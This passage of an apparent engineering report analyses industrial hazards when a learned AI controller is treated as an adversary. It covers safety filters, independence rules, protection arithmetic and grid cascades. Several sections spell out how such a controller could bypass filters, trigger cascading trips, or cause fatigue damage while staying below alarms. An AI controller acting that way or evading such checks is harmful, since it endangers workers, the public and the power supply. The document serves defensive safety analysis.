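3. If the cause and all the safeguards are hackable, how bad is the outcome? The team uses the answer to set a security level from 1 to 4 for that part of the control system, or recommends a safeguard that nobody can hack.

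Marszal treats control loops, alarms that rely on an operator and safety instrumented systems as generally hackable, and mechanical devices as not. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) gives a more detailed list of unhackable devices, including rupture discs, buckling pins (which give way at a set load), mechanical overspeed trips, check valves and relays that monitor the current in a motor or an instrument circuit. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance describes the same search, for accidents whose cause and barriers are all hackable, as a step in a wider cybersecurity risk assessment.

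Marszal's main example is a reactor that uses hydrogen to remove impurities from a chemical. The reaction gives off heat, so cool hydrogen flows in between the beds of catalyst. If the valve for this cooling hydrogen closes, the next bed heats up, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, and the hot metal eventually fails. The PHA lists three safeguards: two alarms that require an operator to respond and one automatic shutdown in a programmable safety system. An intruder could close the valve, silence the alarms, freeze the operators' display and hold the shutdown's output in its normal state, so the whole accident is hackable.

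The example company's rules require security level 2 if one death is possible, and the plant can reach that level with familiar measures. If several people outside the fence could die, the rules require level 4, which most plants could reach only with difficult and expensive changes, so the team looks for an unhackable safeguard instead. A relief valve can't prevent the runaway, and a stronger vessel doesn't help because the temperature has no natural upper limit.

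The team's solution is an analogue copy of the automatic shutdown. A second temperature sensor in the same housing feeds a transmitter, which turns the temperature into a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. For example, if the range is 0 to 800 °C, 600 °C gives 16 milliamperes. When the current passes a set value, a relay opens a contact in the circuit that holds the shut-off valve open, and the valve closes regardless of what the programmable system is doing. The two shutdowns aren't fully independent, because they share the sensor housing and the valve, and a jammed valve would defeat both. Marszal's claim that the copy is inherently safe against cyberattack may well be right.

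The team can ask whether a learned controller could *command* the cause of an accident and every safeguard against it. Suppose the controller sets the flow of cooling hydrogen, so it can command the cause. If it also has authority over alarm settings, or shares the flow sensor that triggers the alarms, it can defeat the alarms. But if the automatic shutdown has its own sensor and no connection to the controller, the controller cannot defeat it, so the accident is not commandable, though it is still hackable.

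The list of commandable accidents is usually shorter than the list of hackable ones, but the accidents on it are harder to deal with. Under Marszal's method, a team can respond to a hackable accident by raising the security level of the control system, but better passwords and firewalls don't protect against a controller that already has authorized access. For a commandable accident, the owner has to use the Phase 4 measures instead, starting with reducing the controller's authority.

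A safeguard should also count as "commandable" if the controller can defeat it without sending it a command. The vessel's relief valve takes no commands, but the controller can still exceed its capacity by fully opening the steam valve. A team that checks only what kind of device each safeguard is would count the relief valve as safe. The review has to check whether each safeguard has enough capacity for the most extreme conditions the controller can create.

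### The independence rules of IEC 61511

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, was written with conventional control systems in mind, and several of its rules limit how much a plant may rely on them. Kenexis, the consultancy that Marszal runs, explains these rules clause by clause in a podcast. Marszal has worked on the related standards committee since 1994.

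An analyst may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), which most companies round to 0.1 failures a year. Marszal considers this rate very pessimistic for an ordinary control loop, since a plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. An owner who wants to assume a lower rate has to design and maintain the loop to the standard's requirements for safety equipment.

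The rule is less reassuring than it seems for a learned controller. It prevents analysts from assuming too low a failure rate, but a newly trained policy has no failure record to show that its real rate is as low as 0.1. Marszal also notes that plants generally don't formally review changes to ordinary control loops. A plant that treated a retrained policy as such a change could replace its controller without anyone revisiting the hazard analysis.

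Other rules limit how much protection an analyst can attribute to the control system. Kenexis illustrates them with a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Many plants have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops, because a full shutdown means a slow and costly restart. The standard lets an analyst claim that this measure reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten. The control system may also supply at most two layers of protection against the same accident, or only one if its own failure starts the accident. So if a faulty flow controller causes the low flow, the plant can't count both a control system alarm and the minimum flame as protection.

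Each of these layers has to be independent of the cause and of the other layers. Marszal stresses that a standby computer that takes over when the main one fails doesn't count as a second layer. With a learned controller, a standby running the same policy will issue the same bad command. The IEC standard also has a clause on failures that several layers might share, and since 2016 it has required a security risk assessment of the safety system.

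An analyst who treats the controller as the adversary should be stricter than the standard. If the learned controller runs the fired heater's fuel valve and the minimum-flame logic sits on the same computer, it is safest to give that logic no credit. If the logic runs on a separate control computer with its own flow sensor and the learned controller can't override it, crediting it with the factor of ten may be reasonable.

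### What a hostile controller does to the arithmetic

Layers of protection analysis multiplies the number of demands a year by the probability of failure on demand. If a relief valve is large enough for the steam valve beneath it and fails on one demand in a hundred, the customary 0.1 demands a year gives 0.001 vessel ruptures a year, or one in a thousand years. Under the policy-as-adversary assumption, the analyst can't use the 0.1, because the controller may create a demand at any time. If it does so once a year, the rupture rate rises to 0.01 a year, or one in a hundred years.

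A controller can create far more than one demand a year. If it creates 100, and each carries a fresh one-in-a-hundred chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure in the year is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

But if the valve has rusted shut, it fails on the first demand, and if it's in good order, it will probably open on all 100. Repeated demands then don't raise the probability of failure above 0.01. The two calculations use the same failure figure, but their results differ by a factor of 63, so the analyst has to know why the device fails.

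In the more realistic case between these extremes, the valve works at first but may stick during the year. Suppose that staff test it every January and that it sticks at a rate of 0.02 a year. The chance that it has stuck rises from almost zero in January to about 2 per cent by December, so it averages the familiar 1 per cent over the year. A controller that creates a demand every few days will almost certainly create one soon after the valve sticks, so the yearly probability of a demand on a stuck valve becomes about 0.02.

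| Situation | Yearly probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| 0.1 demands a year, device fails 1 time in 100 | 0.001 |
| One certain demand a year | 0.01 |
| 100 demands, device either stuck all year or sound all year | 0.01 |
| 100 demands, device may stick during the year | 0.02 |
| 100 demands, each with a fresh 1-in-100 chance of failure | 0.63 |

As HSE explains, the standard practice is to rate a device that rarely has to act by its probability of failure on demand, and one that acts often or continuously by its failure rate over time. The controller has turned a rarely used device into a frequently used one, so the device's published probability of failure on demand is the wrong figure to use. The relief valve's failure rate of 0.02 a year gives the figure in the fourth row directly.

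Relief valves and shut-off valves mostly fall in the third and fourth rows, because a valve stuck by corrosion or dirt tends to stay stuck. But frequent use moves them towards the bottom row, because every opening wears the valve a little. A rupture disc works only once. After it bursts, the vessel stays open and can't build up pressure, but the plant is out of service until someone fits a new disc.

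Human operators are closest to the bottom row. If an operator has a one-in-ten chance of missing each alarm, independently of the others, they will almost certainly miss at least one of 100 alarms. In practice the result may be worse, because an operator who has seen 50 harmless alarms is less likely to believe the next one.

Software doesn't belong in any row, because a mistake in a safety program, like one in a learned policy, recurs whenever the same readings recur. A controller may keep returning the plant to those readings, so averaging over ordinary demands or testing with random inputs is of little use to the analyst.

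The calculation also shows a weakness in the Security PHA Review. Marszal's team stops as soon as it finds one safeguard that nobody can hack. Suppose a company tolerates a fatal accident once in 10,000 years. With a hostile controller and one relief valve, a rupture would occur about once in 50 years, which is 200 times the tolerated rate, even though the controller can't command the valve. Adding an independent hardwired trip with the same failure rate would lower the frequency to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 a year, or once in 2,500 years. The company would still need a third device, more frequent tests or less authority for the controller.

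Wright and colleagues mention CLOPA, a proposed extension of layers of protection analysis that adds security failures to the formula. It would need reliable probabilities for cyber events, and a worst-case analysis avoids that need only by assuming that the controller causes a demand with probability one.

### Programmable safety filters

A programmable safety filter is software that corrects commands before they reach the plant. Unlike a simple clamp, it takes the plant's state into account. It restricts the controller only when the plant is near a limit, so it reduces performance less than a smaller heater or pump would.

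One common type is the **backup-controller design**, which combines a simple controller that engineers trust, a monitor that watches the plant, and a switch. The learned controller runs the plant as long as the backup could still keep it safe. On the oil tank, the backup can turn the heater off. At full power, the oil near the limit warms by about 5 °C in five minutes, so a monitor that checks every five minutes has to hand over at about 174 °C to keep the oil below 180 °C. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes the same arrangement for industries such as nuclear power and calls the backups "Guardian Angels". His examples include emergency diesel generators and a reactor's protection system, and he allows either a physical or a software switch. The proposal is conceptual and has no test results.

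The switch matters as much as the backup. Valiaveedu lists three ways a detection function can fail: it can miss the hazard, misclassify it, or recognise it but fail to send the signal. If the monitor relies on the learned controller's own estimate of its certainty, a confident mistake won't trigger the switch.

The other common type corrects commands gradually, using a **barrier condition**. The water plant proof used a barrier function to show in advance that no command could make the plant unsafe. A filter applies the idea to each command as it arrives. Let $h = 180 - T$ be the oil tank's remaining margin in degrees. The filter requires

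$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it reaches zero. Putting in the tank's heat equation turns this into a limit on the heater's power:

$$P \le 0.8\,(T-20) + 10{,}500\,\alpha\,(180 - T).$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.001 per second, the limit works out as follows:

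| Oil temperature | Most the barrier condition allows | Effect on a 300 kW heater |
|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 710 kW | None |
| 165 °C | 274 kW | Slight reduction |
| 175 °C | 177 kW | Large reduction |
| 180 °C | 128 kW | Just enough to hold the temperature |

If the controller's command is below the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the nearest permitted value. The 300 kW heater can therefore run at full power until the oil reaches about 162 °C, but at 180 °C the filter limits it to 128 kW, the power of the heater that is safe by its size. On a plant with many actuators, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted commands closest to the controller's. There may sometimes be no permitted commands, for example when one limit requires more cooling water and another forbids it because the drain tank is full.

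The guarantee depends on three things that a small heater doesn't need.

The filter needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the temperature sensor reads 10 °C low, the filter will let the oil settle at about 189 °C. If the sensor sticks at 120 °C, the filter never restricts the heater, and the oil heats up toward 395 °C.

The filter needs a valid model of how the tank loses heat. If the fan stops and the tank loses heat at half the rate in the filter's equation, the oil settles at about 186 °C. The same fault with a fixed 128 kW heater would drive the tank towards 340 °C. The error is smaller with the filter because it keeps responding to the measured temperature. An engineer could lower the filter's limit from 180 to 164 °C to allow for both this fault and the 10-degree sensor error, but no margin would protect against a stuck sensor.

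The filter's commands must reach the heater on time, and no other commands may reach it. If the learned controller can also write directly to the heater's power regulator, it can bypass the filter. If the heater's switch welds shut, the filter can calculate the right power, but its commands will have no effect.

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these conditions with a filter for the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore. The filter supervises a learned agent that keeps changing the network addresses of the plant's devices so that an intruder can't map them. A badly timed change could interrupt the plant's control, so a neural network trained to imitate the plant predicts the effect of each proposed change, and the filter rejects any change that would take two tank levels or the water's acidity outside their normal ranges. It doesn't check commands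 to pumps and valves.

In 50 simulated runs, the plant never left those ranges. The closest comparable system, which also used a learned agent, left them five times. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to include an agent that pushes against the filter, whereas the 50 runs covered only normal operation.

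For the filter, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues assume that an attacker can falsify up to 10 per cent of the records used to retrain the neural network, but can't alter the neural network itself or the controller's code. To guard against poisoned records, a separate check compares the change in a tank's volume with the expected inflow and outflow, using a threshold of 0.35 cubic metres an hour, or about 14 per cent of the normal inflow. This check uses physics and doesn't learn from the records. But it reads the valve and pump commands from the plant's network, so an intruder who can falsify those messages may be able to corrupt its results too.

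### Who gives filters credit

Under IEC 61511, a filter that runs in the ordinary control system can reduce the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most, and only if it is independent of whatever caused the problem. To claim a larger reduction, the owner has to build the filter to the full requirements for a safety instrumented function. That is possible for the oil tank's one-line formula but would be much harder for a neural network that predicts a plant's behaviour. The parent standard, IEC 61508, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct software faults at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels, which rank how reliable a safety function has to be.

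ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, takes a more detailed position. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to a safety function. The AI may carry out the function, help engineers develop it, affect it only indirectly, or be separated from it well enough to have no influence. A learned controller that creates extra demands on a relief valve seems to belong to the indirect group. The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards are enough to assess it, and it describes designs in which a conventional supervisor keeps an AI system within safe limits. It gives no number for such a supervisor that an analyst could use in a calculation, and as a technical report it contains no binding requirements. A joint ISO and IEC group has been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

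Aviation is more receptive. Valiaveedu cites an ASTM standard on run-time assurance for aircraft, in which a separate safety monitor limits what a system can do when nobody can fully verify that system. He finds this a useful way to separate safety from performance, but warns that treating the AI as a black box leaves room for unforeseen edge cases.

Nuclear regulators are the most reluctant to credit software as protection. Since 1971, the general design criteria for US power reactors have required protection systems to be separate enough from control systems that they still meet their requirements if any single control component fails. Tier 1 of the NRC's cyber analysis credits only features that don't rely on digital equipment, so a software filter would get no credit there. It might get credit in tier 3, but that tier is about stopping intruders.

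Neither rule was written for AI. Mena, Babicz and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Proposed Standards and Regulations for Artificial Intelligence*, found little or no guidance on how transparent an AI system must be for nuclear use, and urged regulators to set performance requirements. By then the British regulator had tried out a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which it worked through possible uses with the industry. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published considerations for developers, but these high-level principles don't settle how much credit a filter deserves. Valiaveedu notes that the NRC's new licensing route includes a category for reactors that rely less on their operators, although the rule doesn't focus on cybersecurity. If such a plant uses a learned controller, it will have fewer people to catch the controller's mistakes, which makes the question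 of credit more pressing.

An analyst treating the policy as the adversary can reasonably follow the stricter view for high-consequence events. A filter can cut the number of demands on the relief valve and the trip, which reduces wear and avoids shutdowns that interrupt production even when every device works correctly. The analyst would still check that the plant passes without the filter.

### When AI designs or maintains the protection

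Even a relief valve depends on the people and tools that chose its size, set its spring and scheduled its tests. If the same AI system did some of this work for several layers of protection, one mistake could weaken all of them. Valiaveedu argues that analysts should treat AI as a dependent failure mode, meaning that its failures are linked to others, whereas current practice assumes independence. Wright and colleagues reviewed six hazard analysis methods and found that all of them assume that safety controls work and can't be altered, so none would reveal the problem on its own.

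A small shared cause can outweigh a great deal of separate protection. The relief valve and the hardwired trip together gave an accident rate of 0.0004 a year, on the assumption that they fail independently. If one failure in ten is common to both, the rate becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.02 + (0.9 \times 0.02)^2 \approx 0.0023,$$

almost six times as high. Now suppose that the two devices have no faults in common, but that a maintenance model postpones both their tests from one year to two. Each then has nearly a 4 per cent chance of being stuck by the end, and the chance that both are stuck is about 0.0015. The model has made the pair nearly four times less reliable than the annual calculation suggests, without writing to either device.

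Setting the test dates by a rule that only a person can change would remove this link. HSE recommends diverse technology, such as relief valves alongside electronic systems, as a precaution against common-cause failures. The same reasoning supports having different people design the controller and the devices that protect against it, using different tools and data.

Design mistakes are harder to catch because they can pass every check. Suppose an AI assistant records the capacity of the vessel's steam valve as 2 tonnes an hour, when it is 3. An engineer uses that figure to choose a relief valve that vents 2 tonnes an hour. The assistant also builds the simulator with the wrong figure, so the simulated relief valve can always protect the vessel. The learned controller trains on this simulator, and a search for harmful command sequences on it finds none. The real relief valve passes every annual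 test because it opens at 16 bar, although it vents too little steam to protect the vessel. An engineer who took the steam valve's capacity from its maker's data sheet, without the assistant's help, would find the mistake.

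## High-consequence events that remain within reach

If the engineer catches that mistake and fits a relief valve of the right size, the vessel is safe from overpressure, but its owner may still face other HCEs. Some never push a reading past a limit, and others happen because a protective device worked as designed. A CCE team can sort the events on its list into five groups.

| Group | Why the event does or doesn't happen | Example |
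|---|---|---|
| Stopped by physics | The equipment can't produce it, whatever the controller commands | Oil above 180 °C in a tank with a 128 kW heater and a fan that the controller can't stop |
| Stopped by independent protection | A device that the controller can't defeat acts in time | Overpressure in the steam-heated vessel |
| Caused by protection acting correctly | The device saves the equipment, and the shutdown does the harm | A blackout that spreads as generators disconnect |
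| Below every protective threshold | No reading passes a limit, so nothing acts | A weld that cracks after years of heating and cooling |
| Produced only by many sites together | Each site is safe on its own | Many large electricity users leaving the grid at once |

An event counts as stopped by independent protection only if the owner can tolerate how often that protection fails. Few owners would tolerate one rupture in 50 years, which is the rate when a single relief valve protects against a hostile controller.

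The sorting also depends on what the controller can write, and many owners don't know this. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Among AI systems in operational use at industrial sites, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26 per cent. Such a system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the three companies documents whether the combined system can send commands. An owner who doesn't know has to assume that it can.

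### When the protection does the harm

A trip protects equipment, but in CCE, losing the service that the equipment provides also counts as a consequence. If the steam-heated vessel heats a hospital, a controller can cut off the heat by letting the pressure climb from 10 to 14 bar, which makes the safety instrumented system close the second steam valve. The equipment is undamaged, but the wards get cold. Requiring two of three sensors to agree doesn't help, because the pressure really is 14 bar. Every additional trip gives the controller another way to stop the plant, especially if the trip point is close to normal operation.

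The NRC's guide leaves out attacks that merely make a safety system act as designed, which suits a regulator mainly concerned with radiation. A utility that uses CCE can't ignore these attacks, because its critical function is to keep supplying power.

A plant that trips alone can often restart within hours or days. The harm is much greater when one trip causes the next, as it did on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's final report, which attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain. ENTSO-E's summary of the causes mentions no attacker.

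According to the trade publication Digital Substation, which summarises the 472-page report, the first generators tripped at 12:32 and the collapse took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, their entire national loads. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. In CCE's scoring, the blackout would get the maximum score for area but a low score for duration. Digital Substation calls it a systemic failure of voltage management. That is simpler than the panel's own list of factors, but The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) also reports that the panel considered the failure to control high voltage a key factor.

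High voltage can spread because of reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current network that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. A generator disconnects itself when the voltage gets high enough to damage it. But it then stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines it fed carry less load, so the voltage rises further for everyone else. The next generator may then disconnect for the same good reason. (Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has argued that some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, so not every trip in 2025 was necessarily correct.)

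A small invented network shows how little a controller would have to do. Ten solar plants each absorb 50 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power), and the voltage rises by 1 kV for every 25 MVAr they stop absorbing. A learned controller sets the reactive power at four of the plants. The other six trip at 440, 441, 442, 443, 444 and 445 kV.

1. The network is running at 432 kV. The controller tells its four plants to stop absorbing, which adds 8 kV and brings the voltage to 440.
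2. One plant trips, and the voltage rises to 442 kV.
3. Two more plants trip, and it rises to 446 kV.
4. The remaining three trip, and it reaches 452 kV.

The controller issued four ordinary commands and sent nothing to the six plants that tripped. It needed authority over 200 MVAr and a network already close to its upper voltage limit, but it didn't need to know anyone's trip settings. If the network had started at 420 kV, the same commands would have raised it to 428 kV and nothing would have tripped. Spain's rules let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of continental Europe, so the margin there can be small.

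A controller may not need direct authority over reactive power. A solar plant that runs at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power absorbs less reactive power when its output falls. A learned system that can only cut the output of many such plants, for example because the price has dropped, can therefore still raise the voltage.

The owner could prevent this event by restricting the controller to three of the plants, which would limit the voltage to 438 kV. The grid operator could also require generators to stay connected through higher voltages for longer (ride-through). But ride-through gives up some protection of the equipment to protect the service, and the generators' owners bear the risk.

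### Harm that no device notices

Damage can also build up while every reading stays within its limits. Suppose the vessel's controller alternates between opening the steam valve fully for one five-minute step and shutting it for the next. The pressure stays between 9 and 11 bar, below the 12-bar alarm, but the welded joint where the steam enters heats and cools with every cycle.

Repeated stress of this kind causes fatigue. A common rule for welded steel is that the number of stress cycles a weld survives falls with the cube of their size, and thermal stress is roughly proportional to the change in temperature. Suppose that the designer allowed for one cold start a day for 30 years, or 10,950 swings of 160 °C. For a swing of $\Delta T$ degrees, the weld should survive about

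$$N = 10{,}950 \left(\frac{160}{\Delta T}\right)^3$$

swings. The controller produces 144 a day.

| Temperature swing at the weld | Swings the weld survives | Time until it is likely to crack |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 87,600 | 20 months |
| 60 °C | about 208,000 | 4 years |
| 40 °C | about 701,000 | 13 years |

The controller needs authority over one valve, a training score that leaves out wear, and time. No unusual plant condition has to occur.

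A crack may only leak, which would be a nuisance with steam but possibly an HCE with a toxic gas. It also undermines the independent relief valve, which still opens at 16 bar although the weakened vessel may burst at 13. A burst that the valve had prevented is then possible again, even though neither the valve nor its annual test has changed.

How long this could go unnoticed depends mostly on inspections. The American Petroleum Institute's inspection code allows up to ten years between internal inspections of a pressure vessel, so two of the three cracks in the table could appear before anyone looked. Cybersecurity monitoring would probably not help, because a cycling valve leaves none of the traces that intruders do, such as unfamiliar logins. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, an earlier SANS survey of 330 industrial professionals, found that organisations detected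 nearly half of intrusions within 24 hours, though 2 per cent took more than a year. These detection times come from only about 70 organisations that had had an incident. Only 10 per cent of respondents had full visibility of the supervisory level, where operators' screens and setpoints are.

Some intruders have deliberately caused damage slowly. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, sped the machines up for about 15 minutes and then waited nearly four weeks before interfering again. It also replayed normal readings to the operators to hide the abnormal speeds it commanded, which a controller that stays within its permitted range would not need to do.

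Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI, recommends placing checks between an AI system and the plant's controllers that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. The cycling valve passes most of these checks, but the cap on speed would slow the damage considerably. If the valve could move by only 10 percentage points every five minutes, as in the hotels, a full swing would take 100 minutes. Even if each swing did as much damage as before, the 87,600 swings would take almost 17 years instead of 20 months. A limit on cumulative authority, such as ten full swings a day, would stretch them to 24 years.

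Copies of the controller could damage many vessels at the same rate. Vessels that entered service together might then crack within months of each other, but the owner has spare parts for only one or two.

### Many sites at once

A single data centre that switches to its own generators hardly affects the grid. But on 10 July 2024, data centres in the eastern United States drawing about 1,500 MW switched almost simultaneously. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, explains how this happened in its *Incident Review*, published in January 2025.

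A lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV transmission line. The line's automatic equipment tried to reconnect it several times, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one correctly, in 66 milliseconds or less, but the local voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal each time. When the voltage drops, data centres switch their computers to batteries, and then either back to the grid or to generators.

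Many of them also had a counter that switched the site to backup power after a certain number of dips in a given time, typically three in a minute, and kept it there until a person reconnected it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and didn't return for hours.

NERC found that the customers' own equipment, not the utilities, had disconnected all of the load, and the sites had moved to backup power. This left the grid with too much generation for the remaining demand. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC saw no serious danger that day but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grow.

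The event involved no learned controller, but it resembles what one could cause, because many separate sites were following nearly the same rule and received the same trigger within seconds. Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, and that the industry had copied its designs from campus to campus until "correlated design produced correlated tripping".

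To estimate how many sites a shared controller model would need to match the event, let $L$ be the load to move, $s$ the load of one site, $a$ the share of that load that the controller can take off the grid, and $p$ the share of sites where the trigger occurs. The number of sites is then

$$n = \frac{L}{s\,a\,p}.$$

For $L$ = 1,500 MW and a trigger that reaches every site, this gives:

| Load of one site | Controller can move the whole site to backup | Controller runs only the cooling, 20% of the load |
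|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 75 sites | 375 sites |
| 100 MW | 15 sites | 75 sites |
| 300 MW | 5 sites | 25 sites |

According to Savalia, 20 MW is the threshold in NERC's draft rules for registering such sites. If the trigger reaches only half the sites, twice as many are needed. One large operator or one successful vendor could easily reach fifteen sites. The controller would need authority over the switch to backup power, or over the voltage at which it happens. It would also need a reading that all the sites share, such as the grid's voltage or the price of electricity. Disturbing the local voltage also requires the sites to be close together, as they are in Northern Virginia.

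Matching the 2024 event wouldn't produce an HCE, because the grid withstood it. In the Eastern Interconnection, generators aren't allowed to trip for high frequency below 60.5 hertz. If the 2024 frequency rise scales proportionally, reaching that threshold would take about 16,000 MW, or 160 sites of 100 MW. This crude estimate is probably too low, because generators cut their output more as the frequency rises.

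Local voltage would probably cause trouble first. On 22 July 2026, another faulted line in Northern Virginia led data centres to move 2,970 MW to backup power, according to preliminary findings from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region. This raised the voltage, and a second wave of data centres disconnected another 1,099 MW. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. The second wave spread in the same way as the Iberian disconnections, except that it started with loads instead of generators. No further wave followed, and PJM brought the imbalance within its limits in nine minutes. Matching the 3,800 MW total would take 38 sites of 100 MW each.

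The sites could also cause a problem by reconnecting at the same time. NERC warns that large loads should reconnect at a controlled pace, but a shared controller might bring them all back as soon as the voltage looked normal. A random delay of up to ten minutes at each site would spread the return of 1,500 MW over those ten minutes, at about 150 MW a minute.

A hazard study of any one of these sites would find nothing wrong, because the computers kept running. The analyst has to treat all copies of the controller as a single adversary and include the grid in the plant model. But a site's owner rarely has a model of the grid, and the grid operator rarely knows which sites share a controller. US regulators have begun to address part of the problem. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file a first set of mandatory standards for such loads by the end of the year.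 PJM expects the ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

### After someone switches the controller off

Switching the controller off stops its dangerous commands, but operators then have to run the plant manually. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that, in the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), only 15 per cent of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent didn't know.

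The survey asked respondents to imagine running without any centralised control system, which is harder than losing one learned controller. A plant that switches off a learned controller and returns to working PID loops should manage much better than the 15 per cent figure implies. The figure fits better if the owner no longer trusts the control system that the learned controller could write to, or if no conventional controller can do the job, as at the ENEOS column. The answers are also self-assessments and may rest on untested assumptions. In a smaller sample, all the security chiefs expected their plant to keep running after a complete compromise of the office network, but only 14 per cent reported routine technical testing.

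The staffing needed for manual control is easy to underestimate. If a column like the one at ENEOS needs two minutes of manual adjustment in every 15, one operator doing nothing else can look after seven. A site with 20 such learned controllers would need three people on every shift who still knew how to do the work. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of respondents were adopting AI or automation tools to make up for possible staff shortages, and 68 per cent said that losing one or two key people would delay or endanger their incident response.

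Forty-eight hours may not be long enough either. In the 2025 survey, 19 per cent of incidents took more than a month to fix, and those were mostly intrusions. A faulty policy could take longer, because reinstalling a clean copy doesn't fix it. Only a third of the survey's respondents had tested or simulated recovery of their control systems. An owner could run the plant without the controller for one shift a month, including a start-up, so that staff can restart the plant after a trip as well as hold it steady.

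Manual operation doesn't repair damage that has already built up slowly, such as a cracked weld. After such damage, operators may have to keep the vessel at low pressure or shut it down until someone has inspected it.

A controller shared by many sites is also hard to switch off safely. If each site falls back to its own generators when its controller stops, switching off 15 copies at once would remove 1,500 MW of load from the grid and cause the event the operators were trying to prevent. Switching them off a few minutes apart avoids this, but leaves the faulty policy running longer at the last sites.
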